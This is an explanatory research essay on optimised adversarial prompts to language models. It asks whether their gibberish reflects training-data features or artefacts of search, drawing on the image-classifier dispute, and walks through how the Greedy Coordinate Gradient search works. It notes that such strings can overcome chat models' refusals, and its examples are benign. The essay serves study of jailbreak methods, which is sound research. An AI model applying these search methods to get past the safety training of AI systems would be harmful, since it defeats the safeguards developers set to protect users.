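# Do optimised adversarial inputs to language models reflect features of the training data or artefacts of the search?

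## Optimised inputs and the rival explanations of them

An optimised input is text that an algorithm finds by searching for a string that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Such strings usually look like nonsense. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example, "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Given this string, the chat model Vicuna answers much as it does when a user asks it to describe the star formation process. The string contains "of stars" and perhaps a misspelt "effect", but the rest, including a fragment of Cyrillic, has no obvious connection to astronomy.

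Researchers first made such strings as substitutes for handwritten prompts, for instance to extract facts from a model. That use faded as models got better at following plain instructions, according to *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024). Most of the interest now comes from safety, because an optimised string can make a chat model comply with a request its developers tuned it to refuse. The strings also pose an older scientific puzzle. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) calls it paradoxical that a model which has learned to reproduce the statistics of natural language should respond better to sequences far outside them. Either the strings draw on something the model learned from its training text that people overlook, or their oddity comes from the search or the model.

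### What the model computes and what the search changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a continuation d given a prompt p, written P(d | p), is the product of the probabilities of each token in d, given p and the tokens of d that precede it.

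In ordinary training the text stays fixed and the model changes. A search for an optimised input holds the model fixed and changes the prompt. In the star-formation case the target was a set of 100 answers, d₁ to d₁₀₀, that the model had given to the readable prompt, and the algorithm looked for the string p with the smallest loss:

L(p) = −[log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(d₁₀₀ | p)]

The loss is small when the model assigns the answers a high probability after p. Rakotonirina and colleagues used the same principle but targeted one fixed continuation for each string. Both groups used versions of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that swaps one token at a time and favours swaps that lower the loss.

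How closely a string p imitates a readable prompt p* is measured separately, usually by the KL divergence. This is the average of log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) over answers d to p*, and it is zero only if the two prompts give every answer the same probability. The garbled star string scored 4.4, which is closer to the original prompt than the 16.3 scored by "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a prompt GPT-4 proposed after reading the answers.

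Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives every token of a sentence a probability of one in fifty, the sentence has a perplexity of 50. Gibberish scores far higher. Perplexity and loss are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same probabilities, but the search lowers only the loss on the answer. The perplexity of the string before the answer can rise without limit, since the formula above has no term for it.

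The model internally represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 activations per position and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

"Training data" covers two bodies of text. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large corpus to predict the next token. They then tune it into a chat model on a much smaller set of instructions and answers, often including examples of refusal. An explanation based on training data therefore has to specify which of the two it refers to. A string that makes a model describe star formation might depend only on pretraining, whereas a string that overcomes a refusal acts on behaviour that comes largely from tuning. Some of the ability to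 use garbled text exists before tuning. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao et al., 2025) tested base models on garbled versions of simple arithmetic problems, after showing them eight worked examples in plain English. The models solved about half as many problems as they did with the readable versions.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about optimised inputs comes from running together why a string works, why it looks unnatural and why it transfers.

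An optimised string works because of how a particular model connects its tokens to the output, but explaining why it looks unnatural also requires asking why the search found that string rather than another that would have worked. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow about 10⁵¹ combinations, nearly all of them unreadable. If even a small share of the unreadable ones lower the loss, a search that doesn't favour readable text will most likely end at one of them. A string's appearance is therefore weak evidence about the model, and some of that appearance is unrelated to how the string works. When Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens one by one from their ten-token strings, 73 per cent of the strings could lose at least one token without any change to the output.

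*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studies suffixes, which are optimised inputs appended to a request in ordinary language. A suffix made for one prompt may also succeed on a different prompt to the same model or on a different model. Ball and colleagues call these intra-model and inter-model transfer, and complain that the field has shown that transfer occurs without rigorously explaining when and why. The reason a string works on the model it was made for does not explain why it transfers. Melamed and colleagues made strings on Pythia models, a family of open base models in many sizes. Strings from large models worked very well on small ones, while strings from small models did worse on large ones. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the training text alone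 cannot produce that asymmetry.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" appears in the titles of several papers on this subject, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

One meaning of "feature" comes from statistics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a study of image classifiers, defines features as patterns in the data distribution that help to predict the right answer. Some are highly predictive but brittle, and people cannot make sense of them. The equivalent in text would be any regularity that helps to predict what comes next, whether or not a human reader would notice it. A feature of this kind, a data feature, exists in the corpus before anyone trains a model on it.

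The other meaning belongs to the study of what happens inside a network. Stevinson and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the space of activations that stands for some property of the input, such as being in French. On this picture an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M,

where the weight a_j records how strongly feature j is present. An internal feature exists only in a trained model, and it can be active when the property it usually stands for is absent. That possibility is what gives the distinction its importance. Suppose a garbled string strongly activates a direction that normally accompanies text about astronomy. The string may contain a pattern that really does precede astronomical text in the corpus, in which case a data feature is at work through an internal one. Or the string may reach the same direction by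 a route that no training text ever took. An experimenter who looks only at the activated direction will see the same thing in both cases.

### The rival explanations

The oldest explanation, which descends from Ilyas and colleagues, is that optimised inputs contain features of the data. On this view, a string that looks like noise to people carries real information about the continuation for a good predictor of text. Duan and colleagues defend a version of this for language models. They found that strings from their search could substitute for readable passages across a range of models, and that models tuned on garbled instructions followed ordinary instructions about as well as models tuned on readable ones. The explanation also helps explain transfer, since two models with similar training text would learn the same patterns. But the search began from the shuffled words of the original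 passage and kept many of them, which weakens this evidence. When Duan and colleagues barred those words, performance dropped sharply, so the useful information may be in ordinary words that remain in the strings.

A more deflationary explanation is that the strange parts are artefacts of the search. The experimenter fixes the length, starting point and objective in advance, and the algorithm fills every position, whether or not a token is needed there. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the deletable tokens probably arise this way. The explanation is strongest in accounting for how the strings look. It cannot be complete, because some parts of a working string must produce its effect, and the tokens that survived deletion in their experiment did affect the output.

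Another explanation is that optimised inputs exploit behaviour that training left largely unconstrained. A model must produce probabilities for every possible input, but the vast majority of inputs resemble nothing in the corpus, and training puts little direct pressure on how the model responds to them. A search over 10⁵¹ strings may find some for which this unconstrained behaviour happens to be what the experimenter wants. One possible source of such behaviour is under-trained tokens, vocabulary entries so rare in the corpus that the model learned little about how to use them. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimised strings tend to contain rare tokens and conjectured that under-training might be the reason, but they did not test this. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni went further and suggested that models have "fortuitously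 developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural text.

A more specific proposal is that adversarial inputs arise from the network's internal geometry. Networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions representing those features overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary text activates few features at a time, so the overlap does little harm, but a search can find combinations of features that never occur in natural data and whose small effects add up. Stevinson and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in small synthetic networks and found signs of it in image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues had drawn the connection earlier, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but were hesitant to speculate about how much of the problem it explains in practice. None of these experiments involved token strings. The geometric explanation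 is also compatible with the view that adversarial inputs reflect features of the data, because correlations in the data help determine which directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement to the older accounts.

The mixed view separates the string from its effect. *Between the Bars*, a study of optimised strings that defeat refusals, describes them as "bugs" that induce "features", meaning that the text is very unlike anything the model normally processes but causes understandable changes inside it. Two other results fit this description. Melamed, McCabe and Huang could tell optimised strings from natural prompts by a small number of activations, although the two kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suffixes made on different models activate overlapping sets of internal features,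 with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.09 between suffixes and random text. The mixed view may be too easy to accept, because it is compatible with almost any finding unless its defenders specify which features an abnormal string will activate, and how.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we would expect to observe if each explanation were complete on its own. Several entries are inferences from an explanation, and its defenders need not accept them.

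| Explanation | Corpus statistics | Change of search method | Training on the strings | Transfer, same data | Transfer, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned data features | Parts of the string precede such outputs more often than chance | New strings share the predictive parts | Gain on ordinary text, beyond what random strings give | High | Falls as the corpora diverge |
| Search artefacts | Odd parts have no tie to the output | Odd parts change or vanish | Odd parts teach no more than random tokens | Odd parts add nothing | Odd parts add nothing |
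| Untrained behaviour | Rare tokens and unseen combinations | New strings have little in common | Little or no gain | Low, unless both models left the same tokens under-trained | Low |
| Internal geometry | Combinations that ordinary text never produces | Wording differs, but activations move in the same directions | Some gain, because the strings activate useful features | High, if the geometry is similar | Depends on the geometry, not directly on the text |
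| Mixed view | Improbable string with a few parts tied to the output | Wording differs, but the same internal features respond | Gain from the parts that activate ordinary features | High | High where both models have the features |

Some columns separate the rival explanations better than others. Corpus statistics can favour different explanations for different parts of the same string. In the strings of Rakotonirina and colleagues, most pairs of neighbouring tokens never occur in the Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, but the last token and the first token of the output form a pair about as common as one in natural text. Judged by adjacent tokens alone, only the end of the string looks like a feature of the data, but this measure would miss a looser association between a keyword and a topic.

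Changing the search method should expose artefacts directly, but studies of token strings have made this comparison least often. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried a single variant of GCG and expected their conclusions to hold for other algorithms, but left others to test this. Duan and colleagues used a closely related method. Until someone varies the algorithm, a trait common to all these strings could come from GCG as easily as from language models.

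Transfer between models is hard to interpret. In the synthetic networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the rate of transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the geometry of different models converged, and models with similar training data developed similar geometry. Both the data-feature and the geometric explanation therefore predict high transfer between models with the same data. Testing models with different data should help separate the two explanations, but large web corpora overlap, and developers of commercial models seldom disclose theirs. Gong, Lai and colleagues also find, in *Signal in the Noise*, that patterns of interference between features recur across language models with different architectures and training, so transfer to a model trained on another corpus does not rule out the geometric explanation. The search can also select for transfer, as when Duan and colleagues scored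 candidate strings on two models at once, which favours strings that do not depend on either model's peculiarities.

Transfer between models also depends on the kind of input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on the input data, which can transfer, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which generally do not. Token strings are input data. Some optimised prompts are instead raw vectors that match no entry in the vocabulary, and if these fail on a second model, that is not evidence against any of the explanations of token strings.

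One test is to train a new model on the strings, which should not help if they are merely a by-product of the search. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this experiment with image classifiers and took its success as evidence that adversarial inputs reflect features of the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reply that interference between features predicts the same success, because adversarial inputs encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". If they are right, a gain from training shows that the inputs contain something a model can use, but not whether it is a pattern in the data or a mixture of the first model's internal features.

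## The earlier dispute about image classifiers

The experiment that Gorton and Lewis reinterpret comes from research on image classifiers, where adversarial examples posed a similar puzzle some years earlier. An adversarial example in this field is a picture changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier assign it to the wrong class. Earlier work tended to treat such pictures as aberrations caused by the very high dimension of image data or by statistical accidents in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues challenged that view in 2019.

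### Useful and robustly useful features

Take a classifier that sorts images x into two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E stands for the average over the data. In other words, f tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is robustly useful if it keeps a positive average after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

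E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A useful feature that an adversary can turn against the label in this way is called non-robust.

Suppose that each image has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and consists of two measurements. The measurement x₁ equals y in 90 per cent of images and −y in the rest, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The measurement x₂ always equals 0.1y. Dividing it by 0.1 gives it a variance of one and a usefulness of 1. Now suppose that an adversary can change each original measurement by up to 0.2. The worst change to x₁ lowers its average agreement with the label from 0.8 to 0.6. The worst change to x₂ turns 0.1y into −0.1y, which lowers its agreement after rescaling from 1 to −1. So x₁ is robustly useful, while x₂ is useful but non-robust.

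A classifier that relies only on x₂ gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. One that relies only on x₁ gets 90 per cent right in both cases, because x₁ is either 1 or −1 and a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on clean images, so it favours x₂. If people cannot perceive differences as small as 0.2, they will know only about x₁ and will find the classifier's errors under attack inexplicable.

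### The relabelling experiment

Nobody can list the features of real photographs like this, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly. They trained a standard ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image they chose a target class t, altered the image within a small limit until the network assigned it to t, and changed its label to t. To a person, the result might look like a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

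| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The new networks scored far higher, although a person would call every label that did not match the visible content of its picture wrong.

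The two-measurement example shows why this points to features of the data. Suppose the target is always the opposite class, t = −y, and the attack pushes both measurements by 0.2 towards t. Then x₂ becomes exactly 0.1t, whereas x₁ still points away from t in 90 per cent of images. A new classifier that relies on x₂ learns that a positive x₂ means class +1, which also holds for clean images. One that relies on x₁ learns the reverse of the true rule and fails on clean images. Now suppose there is a third measurement, x₃, that is unrelated to the classes in natural images but happens to affect the first network's output. An attack could work by setting x₃ to match t. The new classifier would then learn to follow x₃, and its accuracy on clean images would be no better than chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call the situation with only accidental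 sensitivities such as x₃ "World 1", where good accuracy on clean images is hard to explain, and the situation with useful brittle features such as x₂ "World 2".

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, identified a loophole in the version with random targets. When t is random, the robust feature x₁ has no correlation with t before the attack, but the push of 0.2 creates a slight positive correlation that a new network could learn from. Goh estimated that such correlations could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy. Fixed targets close the loophole. In the example, the average agreement of x₁ with t is then −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the robust feature still points away from the target. The accuracies of 43.7 and 64.4 per cent are therefore better evidence than the higher figures for random targets.

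A companion experiment tested whether the data alone could make a network less vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already altered. They then built a set of images that retained, as nearly as possible, only the features this robust network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way kept 21.9 per cent accuracy under an attack that reduced a normal network's accuracy to zero. The adversarially trained network kept 70.9 per cent. Changing the data therefore made the network less vulnerable, but gave less than a third of the protection of adversarial training.

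### The explanation of transfer

The data-feature explanation attributes transfer, in images as in text, to patterns that different models learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on the altered images with fixed targets. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples succeeded more often on the architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images. We would expect this if the architectures differ in how readily they learn the ResNet-50's brittle features. But the evidence is a correlation across five architectures, and a general resemblance to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers whether or not the shared sensitivities come from the data.

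### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing adversarial examples that contain almost nothing a new network can use. He reasoned that the usual attack follows the gradient towards the target class and so may add real features of that class to the image. For instance, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer.

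To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y),

where L is the classification loss, f is the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others. The loss is small when f assigns the image to the wrong class t while the other ten still assign it to the true class y. Any pattern that all the networks have learned would mislead the ten as well, so the search has to rely on peculiarities of f.

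The attack succeeded on f 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network in only 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next class in the list as the target. The new network scored 2.5 per cent on clean images, well below chance, compared with 23.7 per cent when it was trained on ordinary adversarial examples. When Nakkiran counted the next class as the correct answer, it scored 75.9 per cent. It had learned from the visible content of the pictures rather than the alterations, and so had learned to give dogs the label of the class after dogs.

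The ordinary attack also gave a mixed result. Under one limit on the size of the alteration, the new network's answers matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones (40.4 against 23.7 per cent). Under a different limit, they matched the true labels more often (33.2 against 27.3 per cent). Brittle features were learnable in both cases, but whether they outweighed the visible ones depended on the attack.

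Nakkiran also built a data set with no brittle features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image when each pixel changed by at most 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability came from overfitting to accidents of the particular sample.

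Nakkiran's other objection is that every distribution has non-robust features under the definition given by Ilyas and colleagues, because for any robust feature f there is another function that agrees with f on all the data and behaves differently elsewhere. The two functions are equally useful, since usefulness depends only on images that occur in the distribution, but they can differ in robustness, which depends on altered images that may fall outside the distribution, where the data don't constrain the function. Whether a network is vulnerable in a given direction then depends partly on which function it happened to learn. Goh (2019) raised a related difficulty in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*: a function can satisfy the definition by adding a robust, useful part to a brittle, useless one.

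### The reply in *Distill*

Nakkiran's and Goh's comments appeared in the online journal *Distill* with a response from the original team. In it, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be bugs and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their thesis was that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least some of the vulnerability, so fixing a model's bugs would not eliminate the vulnerability. Nakkiran's examples are consistent with that thesis, but they rule out the stronger reading suggested by the paper's title, that adversarial examples are features as a rule.

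The response also used Nakkiran's result to support the account of transfer. His examples did not transfer and new networks could not learn from them, as expected if transfer and learning both depend on shared features of the data. When Engstrom and colleagues added his data set to their plot of learning against transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend. However, Nakkiran had selected alterations that did not affect the ten other networks, so an eleventh with the same architecture and training data was unlikely to respond to them, whatever causes networks to share sensitivities.

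Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their formal definition includes Goh's composite functions but argued that their experiment excludes them. An attack on such a function would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would still point to the original class, so a new network trained on the attacked images would associate it with the wrong label and fail on clean images. The networks trained on fixed targets did not fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

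Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely learning the old one's behaviour from its labels, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the networks have different architectures, which rules out copying of weights. The new network must instead be acquiring the old one's sensitivity to certain features, and it would not generalise to natural images unless those features did.

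*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the dispute, notes that researchers who were initially sceptical went on to replicate and extend the findings. It also considers whether predictive patterns that people cannot recognise are real aspects of the world or artefacts. Test-set accuracy cannot settle that question, because an artefact of how an image dataset was made can be just as predictive within that dataset as a real pattern.

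### Later tests on images

The basic result has held up. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variant in which the training set contained no pictures of cats. Some pictures of other things were altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat", and a network trained on this set recognised clean photographs of cats. It also tended to classify clean photographs of frogs as trucks, the class towards which the attack had altered the frog pictures. This suggests that the network had learned from the visible content of its training images as well as from the alterations.

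*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) shows theoretically that, for a simple kind of network, the alterations computed by an attack contain enough information about the classes for another network to learn from them.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. Accuracy on clean images was well above chance in all five. It was 59.2 per cent on a set of tissue images, against 11 per cent by guessing, and 81.6 per cent on chest X-rays for pneumonia, against 50 per cent by guessing. But when the test images had blur, noise or changes of contrast, accuracy fell to just above chance on every set except the X-rays, so the non-robust features were mostly useful only on images like those in the original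 collection. Mouton and colleagues chose their target classes at random, so the leakage that Goh identified may account for some of the accuracy. Their claim that the new networks can have used only non-robust features is therefore too strong.

Other work disputes what the learnable patterns are. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) finds that the alterations contain features people can recognise, and suggests that these partly explain the relabelling result. If so, some of what the new networks learn is more recognisable to people than the original account implied.

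The most serious challenge comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether brittle features also help networks trained by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in missing patches or removing noise. They built image sets that retained mainly the brittle or mainly the robust features of a classifier trained on labelled data. They then trained several kinds of network on each set, measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned, and compared this with the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, brittle features gave 64.5% of the natural-image accuracy with labelled training, but only 14.1% with a method based on removing noise and 7.4% with one based on comparing altered copies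 of an image. Robust features gave between 67.2% and 88.0% across all the methods. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between architectures that had learned in the same way, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even if the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to a training method and should not count as real features. Whether they count depends on the definition of a feature, since a pattern that predicts labels in new images is a regularity in the data even if few training methods use it. But their results do show that shared data is not enough for transfer, because all their networks had the same images to learn from. Language models begin with self-supervised training, and nearly all of them learn to predict the next token. On this evidence we would expect transfer between them, but we could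 not tell how much of it was due to the training text and how much to the shared objective.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both sides of the original dispute. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for random targets and 33.4 per cent for fixed ones. With Nakkiran's construction they reached 11.3 and 7.8 per cent. To estimate how common each kind of example is, Crawford and colleagues measured how much each one changed the average output of four sibling networks, which differed from the attacked network only in their random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if this output hardly changed. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64 per cent of successful examples moved the output by less than a tenth of the distance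 between two natural images of the classes concerned. At 8/255 the share was 0.2 per cent. Bugs are therefore easy to find with very small changes, but when larger changes are allowed, the ordinary attack almost always finds something the siblings share.

The two kinds also behaved differently under small random changes such as cropping and rotation. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95 per cent of the time. Examples chosen not to transfer kept it only 4 per cent of the time and mostly reverted to the true class. A training method that makes a network's loss less sensitive to changes in its weights reduced the number of bugs but left the brittle features just as easy to manipulate. These results are good evidence for two distinct weaknesses, but weaker evidence that one of them consists of features of the data. Crawford and colleagues identify data features by their effect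 on sibling networks, and siblings with the same architecture and training could share a weakness that does not come from the data.

### What does not carry over to text

A pixel can change by a barely visible amount, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes are allowed, and for optimised strings the natural choice would be something like "any ten tokens, added at the end". Hardly any feature of a text is robust to such changes, including those that people rely on, since ten words at the end of a film review can reverse its verdict for any reader. The distinction between robust and non-robust features then no longer separates what people notice from what they overlook. The closest counterpart among images is an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*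 reports that even these changes contain enough information about the classes to learn from, but its analysis assumes a network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training images, conditions very different from those of a language model.

Readers can also see the added string. The argument from relabelled images requires the visible content to still match the original class, because then only hidden patterns can explain what the new network learns. An optimised string, however, may contain readable words related to the output, such as "of stars" in the string that produces a description of star formation. A new model could learn from those words, so its success would not be evidence of patterns that readers cannot see.

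A further problem is that a language model trained on a continuation learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from it whatever string comes before, whereas a class label contains almost no information apart from the image it belongs to. Better performance on ordinary text afterwards may therefore have nothing to do with the string. There is also no single label y to correlate a feature with. One substitute would be to measure how much a pattern in the prompt p raises the probability of the real continuation d, by averaging log P(d | p) − log P(d | p′), where p′ is the same prompt without the pattern.

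### Requirements for a text version

A faithful text version would need a small set of possible outputs, so that accuracy has a clear meaning. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to classify short passages into ten topics. The experimenter then searches for token substitutions that make the model choose the next topic on a fixed list, and relabels each altered passage with that topic. Next, the experimenter trains a new model on only the altered passages and tests it on ordinary passages with their correct topics. Accuracy above chance would suggest that the substituted tokens carry patterns that also predict the topic in ordinary text.

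The substitutions would have to be scattered through the passage. If they always came at the end, the new model could learn to use only the last few tokens. It would then fail on ordinary passages, which have no such ending, even if the substituted tokens carried features of the data.

The image studies suggest several controls. The list of targets has to be fixed, because random targets allow the leakage that Goh described. The new model should have a different architecture, to rule out copying of weights, but the same vocabulary, so that it splits the altered text into the same tokens. It should also start from random weights. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained networks because these bring in features from elsewhere, and a pretrained language model has already learned most of what there is to learn about English.

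Tests on text need their own controls. The search should exclude words that a reader would connect with the target topic. A comparison model should train on passages with random substitutions and the same labels, to show how much the labels and the rest of the passage contribute on their own. For open-ended continuations, the comparison model should train on the same continuations with the strings shuffled among them. Only an advantage over that model would be evidence that the strings themselves contribute.

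An experimenter could also adapt Nakkiran's construction directly, by searching for substitutions that mislead one model but not others trained the same way. If features of the training text explain why ordinary substitutions work, a new model should learn much less from these than from ordinary ones. Duan and colleagues addressed a different question when they trained models on garbled instructions, because their models had already learned English and the instructions came with correct answers.

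## How the search shapes the string

Nearly all the token strings discussed so far came from GCG or a closely related algorithm. We need to follow GCG step by step to tell which of the strings' shared traits it could have produced.

### The steps of GCG

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to produce the sentence "The moon is rising over the harbour" and allows ten tokens for the prompt. The loss is −log P(sentence | prompt), as in the star-formation example but with one target instead of 100. The search starts from an arbitrary string, often a row of exclamation marks, and swaps tokens to lower the loss.

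With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to change one token out of ten. Running the model on all of them would take too long, so the algorithm first estimates their effects. The model receives each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. A single backward pass, the calculation that ordinary training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient g at each position. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as the embedding at that position moves in each direction. If this slope stayed the same however far the embedding moved, swapping the current token x for another token v would change the loss by

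(e_v − e_x) · g,

where e_v and e_x are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. A negative value predicts an improvement.

For each position, the algorithm shortlists the tokens with the most negative estimates. It then builds a random batch of candidate strings, each of which replaces one token in the current string with a token from that position's shortlist, and runs the model on every candidate to get its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new string. The algorithm repeats this cycle many times, computing a new gradient each time.

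The linear estimate is older than chat models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool text classifiers by changing single letters. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P made the classifier change its label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent confidence. Because HotFlip chose its changes using the estimate, it needed only one backward pass instead of a separate run of the classifier for every possible letter.

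In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues applied the estimate to prompts and added the exact check. They looked for a few tokens that, placed after a film review, would make a model fill a blank with a word matching the reviewer's verdict. The best tokens they found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these, the model's accuracy was 91.4 per cent, compared with 85.2 per cent for the handwritten "this movie was". *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) refined the estimate by calculating some parts of the objective exactly and averaging the linear approximation of the rest over random tokens.

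*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG draws its candidates from all positions. This makes GCG much more effective for the same number of exact checks. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found working prompts for 40 per cent of harmless target sentences from Wikipedia with GCG and 15 per cent with AutoPrompt. Zou, Wang and colleagues designed GCG to overcome refusals, but its steps work with any loss that has a gradient. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used them to look for prompts that match a given picture.

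### Where artefacts can enter

Some oddities follow from choices the experimenter makes before the search begins. A fixed length forces the algorithm to pad short prompts and rules out good prompts that are longer. The starting string can leave traces. Cherepanova and Zou started from exclamation marks, and one of their strings, which makes Llama 2 describe Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis, still has three in a row next to "what Road in". The experimenter also decides which tokens the search may use. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, excluded every token with characters outside the basic Latin set in its comparison of 14 algorithms. Strings from that comparison therefore cannot contain the Cyrillic fragments found in other studies, even if those fragments would have worked on the models.

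Swapping only one token at a time also affects which strings the search finds. Many words consist of two or more tokens, and if part of a word doesn't lower the loss on its own, the algorithm will rarely keep it long enough to find the rest. The same applies to a grammatical phrase that helps only once all its words are in place. We therefore expect fragments and isolated keywords even where a complete phrase would work better.

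The linear estimate is a subtler source of artefacts. It treats a slope measured at the current embedding as if it continued indefinitely, so it can overrate tokens whose embeddings lie far away. An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the effect. Let the loss for an embedding (a, b) be (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², which is lowest at (1, 1). The current token lies at (0.5, 0), where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is (−1, −2). There are three possible replacements:

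| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| evening | (1, 1) | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| ovsk | (1.5, 1.5) | −4.0 | −0.75 |
| xqarb | (3, 3) | −8.5 | +6.75 |

The estimates rank the tokens in exactly the wrong order. A shortlist of two would contain "xqarb" and "ovsk". The exact check would reject "xqarb", which makes things much worse, and accept "ovsk". But it cannot recover good swaps that the estimates left off the shortlist, such as "evening", the best choice.

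How far this happens in practice is uncertain. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured the quality of the estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, and the targets were harmless. Tokens near the top of GCG's shortlist were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those further down, although their improvements tended to be larger. The estimate also missed many useful tokens.

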